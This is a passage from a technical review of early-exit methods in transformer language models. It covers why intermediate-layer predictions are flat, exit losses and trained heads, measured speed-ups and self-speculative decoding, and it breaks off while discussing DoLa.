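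### What the loss rewards

At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the final distribution gives to the actual next token, y:

loss = −ln p_L(y)

Training follows the gradient of this loss backwards from the output. For a state at the same position, the chain rule gives

∂loss/∂h_ℓ = [I + ∂(u_(ℓ+1) + … + u_L)/∂h_ℓ]ᵀ ∂loss/∂h_L

Attention adds further gradients from later positions. The derivative inside the brackets runs through the later layers, so it pushes the state towards anything those layers can use, in whatever form. The identity matrix I comes from the residual connection and carries the gradient from the final state back unchanged. If we ignore normalisation, that gradient pushes the state towards the correct token's row of W_U, so every layer gets some push towards a state that the output step can decode.

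But the push depends on the error in the final prediction, not the early one. Suppose the final distribution gives the right token 99%, while decoding layer 10 gives it 0.002%. The error that reaches layer 10 through the identity matrix is 0.01 for that token. A loss on layer 10's own prediction would have an error of almost 1, about a hundred times larger. Once the later layers produce the right answer, training puts little pressure on layer 10 to be readable.

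### An unreadable layer with the same loss

A small example shows how far a layer's output can depart from what W_U decodes. In a model with two layers, a four-entry state and no normalisation, W_U uses the first entry as the logit of "Paris" and the second as the logit of "London", and doesn't use the other two. In an altered version of the model, layer 1 also swaps the first two entries with the last two, and layer 2 swaps them back.

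| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Layer 1 adds | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (−1, −1, 4, 1) |
| State after layer 1 | (4, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4, 1) |
| "Paris" in the early-exit prediction | 95% | 50% |
| Layer 2 adds | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (6, 1, −4, −1) |
| Final state | (6, 1, 0, 0) | (6, 1, 0, 0) |
| "Paris" in the final prediction | 99.3% | 99.3% |

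The two models have the same loss, but the altered one has a perfectly flat early-exit prediction.

The residual connection makes such a change harder. If each layer replaced the state, the swap would only rearrange some weights. Because each layer can only add to the state, layer 1 has to cancel the old content and write it again elsewhere, and layer 2 has to do the same in reverse. Layer 1's update grows in length from 3 to 4.4, and layer 2's from 2 to 7.3. The usual penalty on large weights discourages these longer updates. Each layer in a modern transformer also works from a normalised copy of the state, so it can cancel content exactly only if the state's original length can be recovered from that copy.

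However, a deep model has this disadvantage only where the coordinates change. Layers between such changes can work in the new coordinates if their weights are altered to match, so we might expect one large conversion close to the output. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, a small study of model compression, found something like this in Mistral 7B. A linear function of the last layer's input accounted for 93% of the variance in what that layer added, compared with 17% for the first layer and 58% for a middle one. Replacing the whole last layer with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71, whereas removing only its MLP raised it by 3.05. Much of the last layer's effect is therefore close to linear and could be a change of coordinates, but it could also be something else, such as scaling up the logits.

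### Middle layers become less readable during training

If the readability of intermediate layers were a by-product of training, it could get worse as the model improves. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) observed this in *LayerSkip*, where they trained a 24-layer Llama model with 1.5 billion parameters three times, on roughly 26, 52 and 105 billion tokens. With more data, perplexity on computer code fell at the last layer but rose drastically at layer 12. The rise disappeared when they included the early layers' predictions in the training loss.

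Wei and colleagues found a related change in Pythia by comparing saved copies from different points in training. At first, the similarity between a layer's state and the final state rises steadily with depth. By the end of training, it stays low through the middle layers and rises only in the late layers. Wei and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training concentrates the decisive computation in the final layers, but the same pattern would also appear if the middle layers had only changed coordinates.

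Elhoushi and colleagues also give an example in which the model seems to use more layers than a token should need. They decoded every layer of Llama 1 7B while it completed a Python function. The seemingly easy word "for" at the start of a loop became the top prediction only at the last of the 32 layers. "Range" was the top prediction as early as layer 7, but lost that position between layers 22 and 26 before regaining it. This is a single prompt, and the logit lens may be inaccurate at some layers, but we would expect late predictions of easy words when training does not reward finishing early.

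### Scoring every layer

The most direct remedy is an exit loss, which adds up the losses of the early-exit predictions:

loss = Σ w_ℓ · [−ln p_ℓ(y)]

The sum runs over the layers, and the weights w_ℓ add up to one. In LayerSkip, all layers share the model's final normalisation and W_U, so a layer can lower its loss only by producing states that this output step can decode. The weights grow roughly with the square of the depth, because later layers can predict more easily. With the settings for Llama 2 7B, layer 16 has about a fifth of the last layer's weight when both are in the sum. Computing the loss for every layer at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so Elhoushi and colleagues included only some layers at each step and rotated through them.

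They combined this with layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ u_ℓ

Here m_ℓ is 0 if training skips the layer and 1 otherwise. The chance of skipping rises from zero at the first layer to a maximum at the last. If the maximum is 10%, training skips a middle layer of a 32-layer model about 4% of the time. The model then has to predict well even when some late layers' contributions are missing, so it cannot rely on them as much.

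Elhoushi and colleagues applied both methods to finished models, training the Llama 2 models on another 52 billion tokens and Llama 3 8B on another 419 billion. The table gives results before and after this training. NaturalQuestions is a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia perplexity, middle layer | 1,900 → 8.1 | 507 → 10.5 | 110,000 → 12.2 |
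| Wikipedia perplexity, last layer | 4.32 → 4.30 | 3.97 → 3.98 | 5.63 → 5.38 |
| MMLU, middle layer (%) | 38.9 → 40.2 | 49.2 → 52.9 | 27.6 → 38.1 |
| MMLU, last layer (%) | 46.0 → 43.1 | 55.2 → 53.7 | 66.5 → 60.5 |
| NaturalQuestions, middle layer (%) | 0.06 → 4.1 | 0.6 → 4.4 | 0 → 4.6 |
| NaturalQuestions, last layer (%) | 25.1 → 23.2 | 31.5 → 31.8 | 30.3 → 27.5 |

In Llama 2 7B, the middle layer's loss on Wikipedia was originally 6.1 nats higher than the last layer's. After further training, the difference was 0.6 nats, and the last layer was no worse. So a middle layer can be made readable without harming ordinary text prediction.

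The original Llama 3 middle layer had a perplexity of about 269,000 on books and 295,000 on code, more than twice that of an even distribution over the model's 128,256 tokens. Flatness alone can't explain this, because on average the layer gave the right token less probability than an even distribution would. It must also have put substantial probability on wrong tokens.

The gains are much smaller where the model has to retrieve a fact. On NaturalQuestions, the retrained middle layer of Llama 2 7B gets 4% right, compared with 23% at the last layer. MMLU is different because the model only has to rank four options. The middle layer of the original Llama 2 13B scores 49% on it despite a perplexity of 507, so a prediction can be nearly useless for generating text and still rank a few given tokens well.

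It is unclear how much of the last layer's decline on MMLU comes from the method, because Elhoushi and colleagues compared each retrained model with the original, not with a copy that had ordinary training on the same extra text. The new data alone could have lowered the score. Their models trained from scratch do have matched controls, and compared with those, the last layer was slightly worse on some tasks. But these models saw only 26 billion tokens, and many of their benchmark scores were close to guessing, so a real decline could easily go undetected. They also fine-tuned a 24-layer model to turn requests into structured commands. Accuracy rose from zero to more than 75% at layer 12 and fell by 3 percentage points at the last layer.

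Including the first few layers in the training loss isn't enough to make their predictions useful. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) describes a version of T5-large, an encoder-decoder model, trained on the combined losses of all its decoder layers. When it used only a few of those layers to summarise conversations, its summaries were abnormally long and had almost no overlap with the reference summaries. These layers had been trained directly, so the more likely explanation is that a few layers cannot do enough computation.

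### Training a decoder and leaving the model alone

An exit head avoids any cost to the full model if training leaves the model's own weights fixed. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EE-Tuning*, added such heads to Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The simplest head is a new unembedding matrix for one layer. Larger versions put a normalisation step, an MLP or a complete transformer layer in front of it. If q_k is the distribution from head k, its loss is

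loss_k = −ln q_k(y)

Each head is trained independently on about 1.3 billion tokens. A head with an extra transformer layer does more than decode, because it can also bring in context from other positions and continue the computation.

Salfati used simpler heads, each made up of a normalisation step and a matrix, at three depths of Mistral 7B. The table compares how often the heads' top token matched the full model's.

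| Decoded after | Model's own output step | Trained head |
|---|---|---|
| Block 15 of 32 | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| Block 23 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| Block 27 | 33.7% | 49.4% |

Salfati concludes that the middle layers hold predictive information in a different form from the one the final output step uses. That explains why a trained head does better, but even at block 27 it disagrees with the full model about half the time. Better training would probably help somewhat, since each head has more than 130 million weights and Salfati trained it on only about 8,000 tokens. A larger run on three models, with 866,000 tokens, reached 35–53% agreement.

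Researchers disagree about the best loss for a head. Salfati found that training it to predict the actual next token worked better than training it to match the model's whole distribution. Valade (2024), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Dynamic Self-Speculative Decoding*, found the opposite on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This may be because Salfati wanted the right top token, while Valade also wanted the head to be uncertain when it was likely to be wrong.

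Valade's matching loss, as written, is KL(q_k ‖ p_L), which reverses the order of the distributions in the tuned lens's loss and so changes what an uncertain head should predict. In the earlier example, the head cannot distinguish two prompts whose outputs are 95% "Paris" and 95% "Rome", each with 5% on the same third token. The tuned lens's loss is lowest when the head splits its prediction evenly between the cities. If each output also gives the other city 0.01%, Valade's loss is lowest with about 72% on the third token and only 14% on each city, because it heavily penalises putting probability on a token that has very low probability in either output. The same missing information can therefore produce a flat prediction or a fairly sharp one, depending on the loss.

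A head's initial weights also affect its confidence. Valade's heads that began as copies of the model's output layer were overconfident even when wrong. Heads that began with random weights did worse at first, then overtook the copies and gave higher entropy on uncertain predictions. Since all these heads decoded the same states, a trained head's entropy partly reflects how it was trained.

### Rewarding one internal layer

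Tan and colleagues changed the model itself by applying reinforcement learning to a single internal layer. The full model writes eight answers to each mathematics problem, and each answer gets an advantage Â, which is positive if it scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Training then changes the probabilities that the chosen layer's early-exit prediction gives to the tokens of that answer. For each token, it maximises

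min(ρ Â, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) Â), with ρ = p_ℓ(token) / p_ℓ,old(token)

The clipping removes the reward for moving a token's probability more than 20% from its previous value in the desired direction. The gradient reaches W_U and the layers up to the chosen one, but not the layers above it.

When Tan and colleagues rewarded layer 6 of the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, that layer's state became more similar to the states of later layers. But with prolonged training, its predictions moved away from those of later layers again, and the full model's perplexity rose. They therefore rewarded layer 6 only at the start, then switched to ordinary reinforcement learning on the final output. After 30 steps on layer 6, the model averaged 58.5 on four sets of competition mathematics problems, compared with 55.1 for ordinary training alone. After 50 steps on layer 6 the average was 42.1, and after 70 steps it was 9.9,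 both below the model's average of 47.4 before any of this training.

The damage doesn't prove that a readable layer 6 is bad for the final prediction. Layers 7 to 36 had learned to work with the old states and received no updates while those states changed. W_U changed too, which altered the final output directly. LayerSkip trains all the layers together, so the later ones can adapt.

The benefit looks less general in results for other layers and models. The table gives the average score for runs that rewarded an internal layer during the first 20 steps (30 for Qwen3-4B). The OctoThinker models are Llama models with extra pretraining.

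| | Ordinary training | Early layer first | Middle layer first | Late layer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 58.5 (layer 6) | 58.0 (layer 26) | 58.3 (layer 35) |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2 | 66.4 (layer 6) | 53.6 (layer 21) | 60.7 (layer 35) |
| OctoThinker-3B | 18.6 | 4.4 (layer 6) | 6.9 (layer 16) | 19.6 (layer 26) |
| OctoThinker-8B | 24.1 | 4.3 (layer 6) | 4.0 (layer 16) | 27.8 (layer 30) |

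In Qwen3-4B, the choice of layer hardly matters, so the gain may not come from making early layers more like later ones. In both Llama models, rewarding layer 6 removed most of the benefit of training. Llama's predictions sharpen much later than Qwen's, so making layer 6 behave like an output layer may require a larger change to its states, though this is a guess based on only two model families.

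Because Tan and colleagues leave out the final normalisation, layer 6 could also sharpen its prediction just by producing longer state vectors. But a variant with normalisation still averaged 56.8 on Qwen3-4B, so longer vectors can't account for the whole gain.

### Looped models

A looped model runs the same block of layers several times, so each layer is used both early and late in the computation. This helps to separate the effect of a layer's position from the effect of its weights. Blayney and colleagues used the logit lens to choose answers to school science questions at every layer on every pass of four looped models. Accuracy generally rose towards the end of the block.

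The pattern was clearest in Ouro, which runs 24 layers four times and has no separate layers before or after them. Each pass ends with a state that the output step can decode. In later passes, the first layers make the state harder to decode, and the last layers make it easier again. Prediction and suppression neurons are inside the repeated block, so they act on every pass. In the other models, they are mostly in the coda, a few layers that run once after the final pass.

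The training objectives probably explain this difference. Ouro's training sums the losses from its passes, so each pass ends with an exit loss. Parcae, another of the four, trains with a random number of passes and always runs its coda afterwards. This rewards a state that the coda can use after any pass, but W_U never has to decode that state directly. In both models, the sharpening neurons are located where the loss requires a state that W_U can decode.

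Blayney and colleagues found that entropy followed a similar profile within each pass and did not clearly fall from one pass to the next, so more passes did not make the predictions meaningfully sharper. The sharpness of a layer's predictions seems to depend more on how close the layer is to a scored output than on how much computation comes before it.

Ouro's loss of readability at the start of each later pass could mean that the middle of the computation requires a different kind of state. But the first layers of the block also have to process the input tokens on the first pass. Because every pass uses the same weights, these layers may repeat that processing later whether or not it helps.

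Blayney and colleagues also trained small looped models with a loss on the final state only. Each pass through the loop still developed the attention patterns of a complete ordinary model. They did not report decoded predictions for these models, so their results don't show whether a pass can end in a readable state without being directly trained to.

### Is flatness necessary for a good final prediction?

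Much of the flatness seems to be a by-product of training. LayerSkip removed about 90% of the difference in loss between the middle and last layers of Llama 2 7B, and the last layer predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. A middle layer's state also has room for a confident prediction alongside a great deal of other content. In the earlier example based on Llama 2 7B, giving one token half of the probability took up less than 1% of the state's squared length.

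The missing computation is harder to avoid. Even after retraining, predictions from the middle layers are right on few factual questions, and the first layers of T5-large cannot produce a usable summary. At those depths, a well-calibrated prediction would often have to be flat. An exit loss may move some of the computation earlier, but the early layers also have to prepare information for later layers and positions, which could compete with predicting the next token. The lower MMLU scores might come from this conflict, or only from the change in training data.

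Training exit heads on both an ordinary model and a matched model with an exit loss would help to separate two effects of that loss. If the heads did just as well on the ordinary model, the exit loss would mainly have changed the form of the intermediate states. If they did worse on the ordinary model, the exit loss would also have moved useful computation to earlier layers. Comparing the two models' last layers would then show how much this change worsened the final predictions, provided that both models had trained on the same data for long enough to be competent.

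## How much computation can be saved by stopping early?

Stopping an ordinary model early and using its own output step seems to save little computation if the answers must stay the same, though the lowest estimates of the savings are probably too low. Recent systems with a model or readout trained for early exit mostly run about 1.1 to 1.6 times as fast, sometimes with a serious loss of accuracy. Letting early layers draft tokens for the full model to check makes generating code about 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast and leaves the output unchanged, but it saves time rather than computation.

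### The stopping rule

An early-exit system computes a confidence score c_ℓ from the prediction at each layer where it may stop. It outputs the top token at the first layer where

c_ℓ ≥ λ_ℓ

and runs the whole model if no layer reaches its threshold λ_ℓ. The score is usually the top token's probability, its lead over the second token, or the negative of the entropy.

This rule rejects flat predictions even when they are correct, and accepts confident predictions even when they are wrong. In the earlier example with four cities, a threshold of 80% would reject layer A, which ranks the right city first, and accept layer B, which assigns a high probability to the wrong one. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that accepts layer A also accepts layer B.

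A failed check also costs computation, because the system has to score the whole vocabulary to find out how confident the prediction is. Suppose a model has L layers and one possible exit, at layer E. If the output step costs as much as U layers and a share r of tokens exit, the average saving per token, in layers, is

r(L − E) − (1 − r)U

Tokens that exit early skip the remaining layers, but every other token needs an extra output step. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, puts the computation for this step, U, at the equivalent of 9.2 layers in the 24-layer Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.4 layers in the 28-layer version with 7 billion. With an exit halfway up, at least 43% of tokens must exit before the smaller model saves any computation, compared with 15% for the larger one. If flat predictions keep too many tokens from exiting, an early-exit system can be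 slower than the full model.

### CALM and its guarantee

In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), Schuster, Fisch and colleagues developed CALM, an influential early system, for an encoder-decoder T5 model with eight decoder layers. They trained the model with an exit loss on every layer.

An oracle test estimated the possible saving by stopping each token at the first layer whose top prediction matched the last layer's. A real system cannot do this, because it would have to run the last layer to check for a match. In the test, the model needed on average only 1.5 layers per token for news summaries, 1.3 for translation and 1.2 for answering questions, with almost no loss of quality.

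Stopping a token early also affects later tokens, because attention at layer 6 reads the layer 6 states of earlier tokens, and a token that stopped at layer 2 doesn't have one. CALM copies the layer 2 state to the higher layers, and each computes its own attention keys and values from it. In the oracle test, this changed the summaries' ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference text, from 38.32 to 38.24. Copying the layer 2 keys and values instead reduced it to 23.02.

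CALM chooses its threshold by comparing whole outputs. The user sets a tolerance δ for the average difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Starting with a high threshold, the system generates text for n calibration prompts, measures the average difference Ê, and computes

p = exp(−2n · max(0, δ − Ê)²)

If p is at most 0.05, the procedure tries a slightly lower threshold, and it keeps the last threshold that passed. With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, the measured difference must be below about 0.061 to pass. The gap between 0.061 and 0.1 allows for chance, so with 95% probability the true average difference stays within the tolerance for new prompts of the same kind. Schuster and colleagues use a somewhat tighter bound in practice.

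At a tolerance of 0.25, CALM used 2.6 of the eight layers for summaries and ran 2.57 times as fast. At 0.1 it used 5.7 layers and ran 1.41 times as fast, but the decoder performed more than twice as many arithmetic operations as without early exit. The checks for whether to exit caused the increase, but they added little time because the next layer could start while a check was running.

### An oracle test on newer models

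Wei and colleagues asked whether recent models still leave room for early exit without extra training. They tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT-OSS and Mamba families on 100 prompts from each of four datasets: GPQA (difficult science questions), GSM8K, HumanEval (programming problems) and MMLU. They compared each layer with the last using the cosine similarity of the hidden states and of the logits, and the overlap between the top ten tokens. Similarity generally stayed low until the late layers. It rose earlier and more smoothly in Llama2-7B than in Llama3-8B or the Qwen models.

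They then combined similarity and potential savings in an early-exit adaptability score. If S_ℓ is the cosine similarity between the logits at layer ℓ and the final logits, each layer scores

A_ℓ = [(1 + S_ℓ)/2]^α · [(L − ℓ)/L]^(1 − α)

The first factor rescales the similarity to between 0 and 1, and the second is the share of layers that an exit would skip. The model's score is the average over all layers except the last. Wei and colleagues do not give the value of α, which sets the balance between the two factors.

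For each token, their oracle test ran the whole model, found the first layer whose logits were similar enough to the final logits to reach a threshold, and output that layer's top token. They searched for the threshold that skipped the most layers while keeping the loss of accuracy within 5%.

| | Adaptability score | MMLU accuracy (%) | MMLU layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K layers skipped |
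|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.52 | 41 → 38 | 4.69% | 21 → 17 | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 54 → 52 | 0.18% | 37 → 33 | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.47 | 76 → 73 | 0.32% | 85 → 82 | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 24 → 24 | 0.00% | 53 → 53 | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 41 → 39 | 0.10% | 54 → 51 | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 74 → 69 | 7.26% | 61 → 57 | 4.48% |

The 5% limit must mean percentage points, because Llama2-7B's fall from 21% to 17% on GSM8K is a relative loss of 19%. The figures for skipped layers are percentages of the model's depth, averaged over tokens. For Llama3-8B, 0.18% of 32 layers is about one skipped layer every 17 tokens. Even skipping 7.26% of layers, the largest figure, would make the model at most 1.08 times as fast, not counting the time taken by any exit checks.

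The threshold search adds some uncertainty. With 100 prompts, each question is worth one percentage point, so a few answers can decide which threshold qualifies. Wei and colleagues also appear to have chosen each threshold on the same prompts they report, which would favour early exit. Qwen2-7B's MMLU result is especially hard to interpret because the full model scores 24% on four-option questions, no better than guessing.

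### Do newer models leave less room?

Wei and colleagues report that early-exit potential declines across model generations, but in their scores the only clear decline is between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Llama 3.1 to 3.3 score between 0.44 and 0.46, and Llama 4 scores slightly higher at 0.47. Qwen's scores rise with each generation, from 0.36 for Qwen2 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 and 0.51 for Qwen3. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models, has the highest score of all 19 models.

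GPT-OSS-20B is also a counterexample to the claim that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, have less early-exit potential than dense ones. That claim is based on a comparison between two Qwen3 models. Llama4-Scout, another mixture-of-experts model, scores slightly higher than the dense Llama3-8B. The evidence that post-training reduces this potential is similarly narrow, because it comes from versions of a single model, Qwen3-4B.

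Small differences in the score mean little. If the logits at every intermediate layer of a 32-layer model had a cosine similarity of zero with the final logits, the model would still score between 0.47 and 0.50, whatever the value of α. Llama3-8B and Llama4-Scout score about the same as such a model. The score is also a poor predictor of the oracle results. Qwen3-8B scores almost as high as Llama2-7B, but it skips 0.10% of its layers on MMLU, while Llama2-7B skips 4.69%.

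### Is cosine similarity a fair measure?

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the logit vector, so it doesn't penalise a prediction for being flat. Layer A's logits are the final logits divided by ten, so the cosine similarity between the two is 1. Ignoring length is reasonable for an oracle that only needs the top token.

However, adding the same number to every logit changes the cosine similarity but not the softmax output. The final logits in the four-city example are (3, 0, 0, 0), and those at layer B, which predicts the wrong city, are (0, 3, 0, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0. If we add 10 to all eight numbers, both predictions stay the same, but the similarity rises to 0.98. Layer B would then pass the threshold of 0.91 that Wei and colleagues chose for Llama3-8B on MMLU. With a real vocabulary, the similarity also depends heavily on thousands of tokens that the model would never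 output.

A shared offset could explain part of GPT-OSS-20B's high score. Its logit similarity is high and stable at all depths, while the overlap of its top ten tokens fluctuates. Hu also found that, despite its high score, GPT-OSS-20B's tokens settled much later than those of Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting the average logit before computing the similarity would show how much of the score comes from an offset.

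The oracle test also understates how much computation could be saved, although Wei and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. An oracle that stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the full model's, as in the CALM experiment, would reproduce the full model's text exactly. No states would be missing, because Wei and colleagues recompute every state for each new token. If two thirds of Llama 3.1 8B's tokens settle before the last quarter of the layers, as Hu found, this oracle would skip at least 17% of the layers on that text. That is far more than the 0.18% for Llama3-8B, even if the saving would be smaller on less repetitive text.

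*WAVE*, by Kim, Lee and Kim, reports an average speed-up of up to 1.4 times on Llama 2 7B, with no training and no loss of output quality. This practical system also exceeds the supposed limit of 1.05 times, the most that an oracle skipping 4.69% of the layers could reach. It checks for exits only within a preselected range of layers and scores a small part of the vocabulary at each check.

### What training adds

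Intermediate states can support better predictions than an untrained readout produces. Kaplan tested predictions made halfway through the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, counting one as acceptable if its top token was among the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the full model's probability. The model's own output step gave an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time, while a trained affine map did so 61–78% of the time. A small neural network with three times as many parameters raised the average only from 63.8% to 64.5%. Kaplan concludes that the remaining errors come from information missing at that depth.

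Training the whole model makes early exit more practical. In *FlexEE*, Xie, Li and Kang (2026) started from the LayerSkip version of Llama 3 8B, whose intermediate predictions are sharper than the original's. They took the 80 most likely tokens at layer 8 and scored only those at later layers, so each check took little computation. They set the thresholds to require 99% agreement with the full model on calibration text. On MMLU, the model stopped at layer 22.3 of 32 on average, skipping 30% of the layers, and accuracy fell from 60.0% to 59.9%.

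The rule behind this 30% has no access to the final output, yet the figure is far above the 0.18% that Wei and colleagues' oracle found for the original model. Their adaptability score is only slightly higher for LayerSkip (0.54) than for the original (0.46). But the LayerSkip model had already lost about six points on MMLU before it skipped anything. Early exit also raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.20 to 7.41, so multiple-choice accuracy doesn't capture all of the harm.

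Other systems train only a readout and leave the model unchanged. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) describes one that always stops after 21 of 26 layers and uses an affine map to predict the final state. On 3,000 test examples from one task, it scored 0.618, compared with 0.619 for the full model. Stopping at a fixed layer is much riskier halfway through the model. When Kaplan stopped there for every token in a 24-layer model, the text typically became incoherent after about eight tokens, because each error became part of the context for the next prediction.

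| | Model | What they trained | Speed-up | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Nothing | Up to 1.4× | No loss reported |
| Xie and colleagues | LayerSkip Llama 3 8B | The whole model | Up to 1.25× | MMLU 60.0% → 59.9%, perplexity 6.20 → 7.41 |
| *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* | 26-layer model | One affine map | 1.22× | Task score 0.619 → 0.618 |
| Kaplan | Llama 3.1 8B | One affine map | 1.20–1.59× (estimated) | Arithmetic problems solved 60 → 40 of 60 |

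Xie and colleagues' speed-up rises to 2.83 times when half the model's weights don't fit in the graphics processor's memory, because skipping a layer then also avoids loading it.

Kaplan's estimates appear to count one output step per token, but a token that fails the confidence check needs a second one at the last layer. Counting that second step would lower the range for Qwen2.5-7B from 1.13–1.38 to about 1.06–1.33. Timings on a laptop came within about 2% of the estimates, but for that test Kaplan set the exit rates in advance instead of checking confidence as the model ran.

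The share of tokens that exit early can be a poor guide to how much computation is saved. *TIDE* (2026) reports that 99% of generated tokens exited early in tests on two 8-billion-parameter models, but throughput rose by at most 8.1%. Filling in missing states also takes time. *River-LLM* (2026) gives a theoretical speed-up of 3.3 times for Llama 3.2 1B, with a 6% drop in accuracy on GSM8K, if checking confidence and filling in missing states took no time. According to Kaplan, the same system achieves speed-ups of 1.71 to 2.16 times in practice on mathematics and code.

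### Confident mistakes

Kaplan's arithmetic results show how much confident mistakes can reduce accuracy. Three models each solved all 60 word problems when run in full. When they could exit halfway through their layers at a confidence threshold of 0.7, they solved 10, 12 and 28. Raising the threshold to 0.85 improved the two larger models' scores to 34 and 40, but the smallest solved only 11. In one answer about a car that travels 75 miles, the early-exit system wrote "Miles: 1000".

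Yet arithmetic had looked safest. At the 0.7 threshold, 87% of the 7-billion-parameter model's early predictions on arithmetic were acceptable, the highest rate among the seven kinds of text in the study. Most of the roughly 200 tokens in an answer are formulaic wording that the model can predict early. Perhaps five state the result, so errors in them barely change the average. The test is also easier to pass just before a number, where the full model may give several digits substantial probability.

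CALM's guarantee is similarly limited by its measure of difference. A summary with one wrong date can overlap almost completely with the correct one. Setting thresholds separately for each kind of text can make the problem worse. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Kaplan's procedure set a threshold of 0.30 for arithmetic, at which 96% of tokens would exit halfway. For explanations in Chinese, it set a threshold of 0.98, at which 8% would exit.

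Valade found a more gradual trade-off with exit heads on Pythia 2.8B. Thresholds set for 90% agreement with the full model gave a 12% speed-up, calculated from the average exit layer. Accuracy on PIQA, which has two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, fell from 74.2% to 73.0%. At 50% agreement the speed-up was 59%, but accuracy fell to 61.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Salfati saved 6.4–26.9% of computation on Mistral 7B, but perplexity rose markedly. Salfati also found that high confidence did not reliably mean a correct prediction on new text.

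### Letting early layers draft

Self-speculative decoding avoids this loss of quality by checking every early prediction with the full model. The early layers draft several tokens, and the full model then processes them all in one pass. It keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first mismatch with its own predictions, then adds one more token. With greedy decoding, the output is the same as the full model would produce alone, so a confident early mistake wastes time but does not change the text.

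If each drafted token has an independent chance a of matching, and drafting one costs a share c of a full pass, a draft of d tokens gives a speed-up of about

(1 + a + a² + … + a^d) / (1 + dc)

This assumes that checking the draft takes about as long as generating one token normally. That is roughly true for a single user, because most of the time goes into moving the model's weights into the processor, and one pass moves them once for the whole draft. With a = 0.7, c = 0.15 and d = 4, each round produces 2.77 tokens in the time of 1.6 passes, a speed-up of 1.73. But the full model processes five positions to produce those 2.77 tokens, so the arithmetic per token rises by about 80%.

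Ha, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing self-speculative decoding approaches for accelerating LLMs*, compared five such methods on the same hardware. Three draft from early layers, and two (SWIFT and Draft & Verify) skip layers throughout the model. These are their results for the LayerSkip version of Llama 2 7B on HumanEval:

| | Share of the model used for drafting | Drafted tokens accepted | Speed-up |
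|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 61% | 99% | 1.10× |
| Draft & Verify | 47% | 83% | 1.05× |
| LayerSkip | 25% | 67% | 1.60× |
| DEL | 19% | 73% | 1.86× |
| Kangaroo | 7% | 57% | 1.73× |

Drafting with little computation matters more than drafting accurately. Early-exit methods can also reuse their drafting computation during the check, while methods that skip layers throughout the model have to start again. Across the three model sizes, average speed-ups on HumanEval were 1.49–2.67× for early-exit methods and 1.04–1.48× for layer skipping. On news summaries, early-exit speed-ups were lower, at about 1.1–2.1×. DEL reached 5.9× on some programming problems, but only because the model was stuck repeating one token, which even the first layer could predict.

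Kangaroo drafts tokens from layer 2 of the 7-billion-parameter model through a small trained adapter, and the full model accepts more than half of them. Kangaroo stops drafting when its confidence falls, so the drafted tokens are mostly easy ones. Valade used calibrated entropy thresholds for the same purpose on Pythia 2.8B, and the full model accepted 88.8% of the drafted tokens, compared with 53.6% for the best fixed settings. Ha and colleagues' results suggest that a higher acceptance rate does not necessarily bring a similar gain in speed.

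Early layers may not be the best source of drafts, either. A separately trained drafter doesn't depend on the large model's intermediate states being readable, and *Verification-Aware Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports a 4.97× speed-up on code for Qwen3-4B using one. This figure isn't directly comparable with Ha and colleagues' results because the model and test conditions differ.

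## Can early-exit predictions still signal truth, confidence or reasoning?

Early-exit predictions can help detect wrong answers, even at layers where each prediction looks nearly uniform. It is less clear how much they add beyond the final layer's confidence. They have been less useful for correcting answers, partly because a flat prediction barely favors one answer over another.

### Contrasting an early layer with the last one

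Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, proposed a way to reduce factual errors without training. They assumed that early layers favour plausible words and that later layers add facts. In their example, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while "Olympia", the actual capital of Washington State, becomes more likely in the higher layers. DoLa therefore scores each token by how much its probability rises between an early layer ℓ and the last layer:

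score(v) = ln p_L(v) − ln p_ℓ(v)

If the early prediction is uniform, p_ℓ(v) is 1/V for every token and the score becomes ln p_L(v) + ln V. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the contrast has no effect. If the early prediction is nearly uniform, the contrast has very little effect. For example, if the early logits of two tokens differ by 0.3, the contrast changes their relative odds by a factor of 1.35, so it can reverse their order only if the final layer favors one over the other by less than that factor.

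DoLa chooses the early layer separately for each generated token. It takes the candidate layer whose prediction is furthest from the final one, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(p_L ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_ℓ ‖ m), with m = (p_L + p_ℓ)/2

This is zero for identical distributions and at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Chuang and colleagues reasoned that a large divergence means the later layers have added a lot of knowledge. But a uniform prediction is also about as far as possible from a confident one. Suppose DoLa can choose between two early layers of a model with GPT-2's vocabulary:

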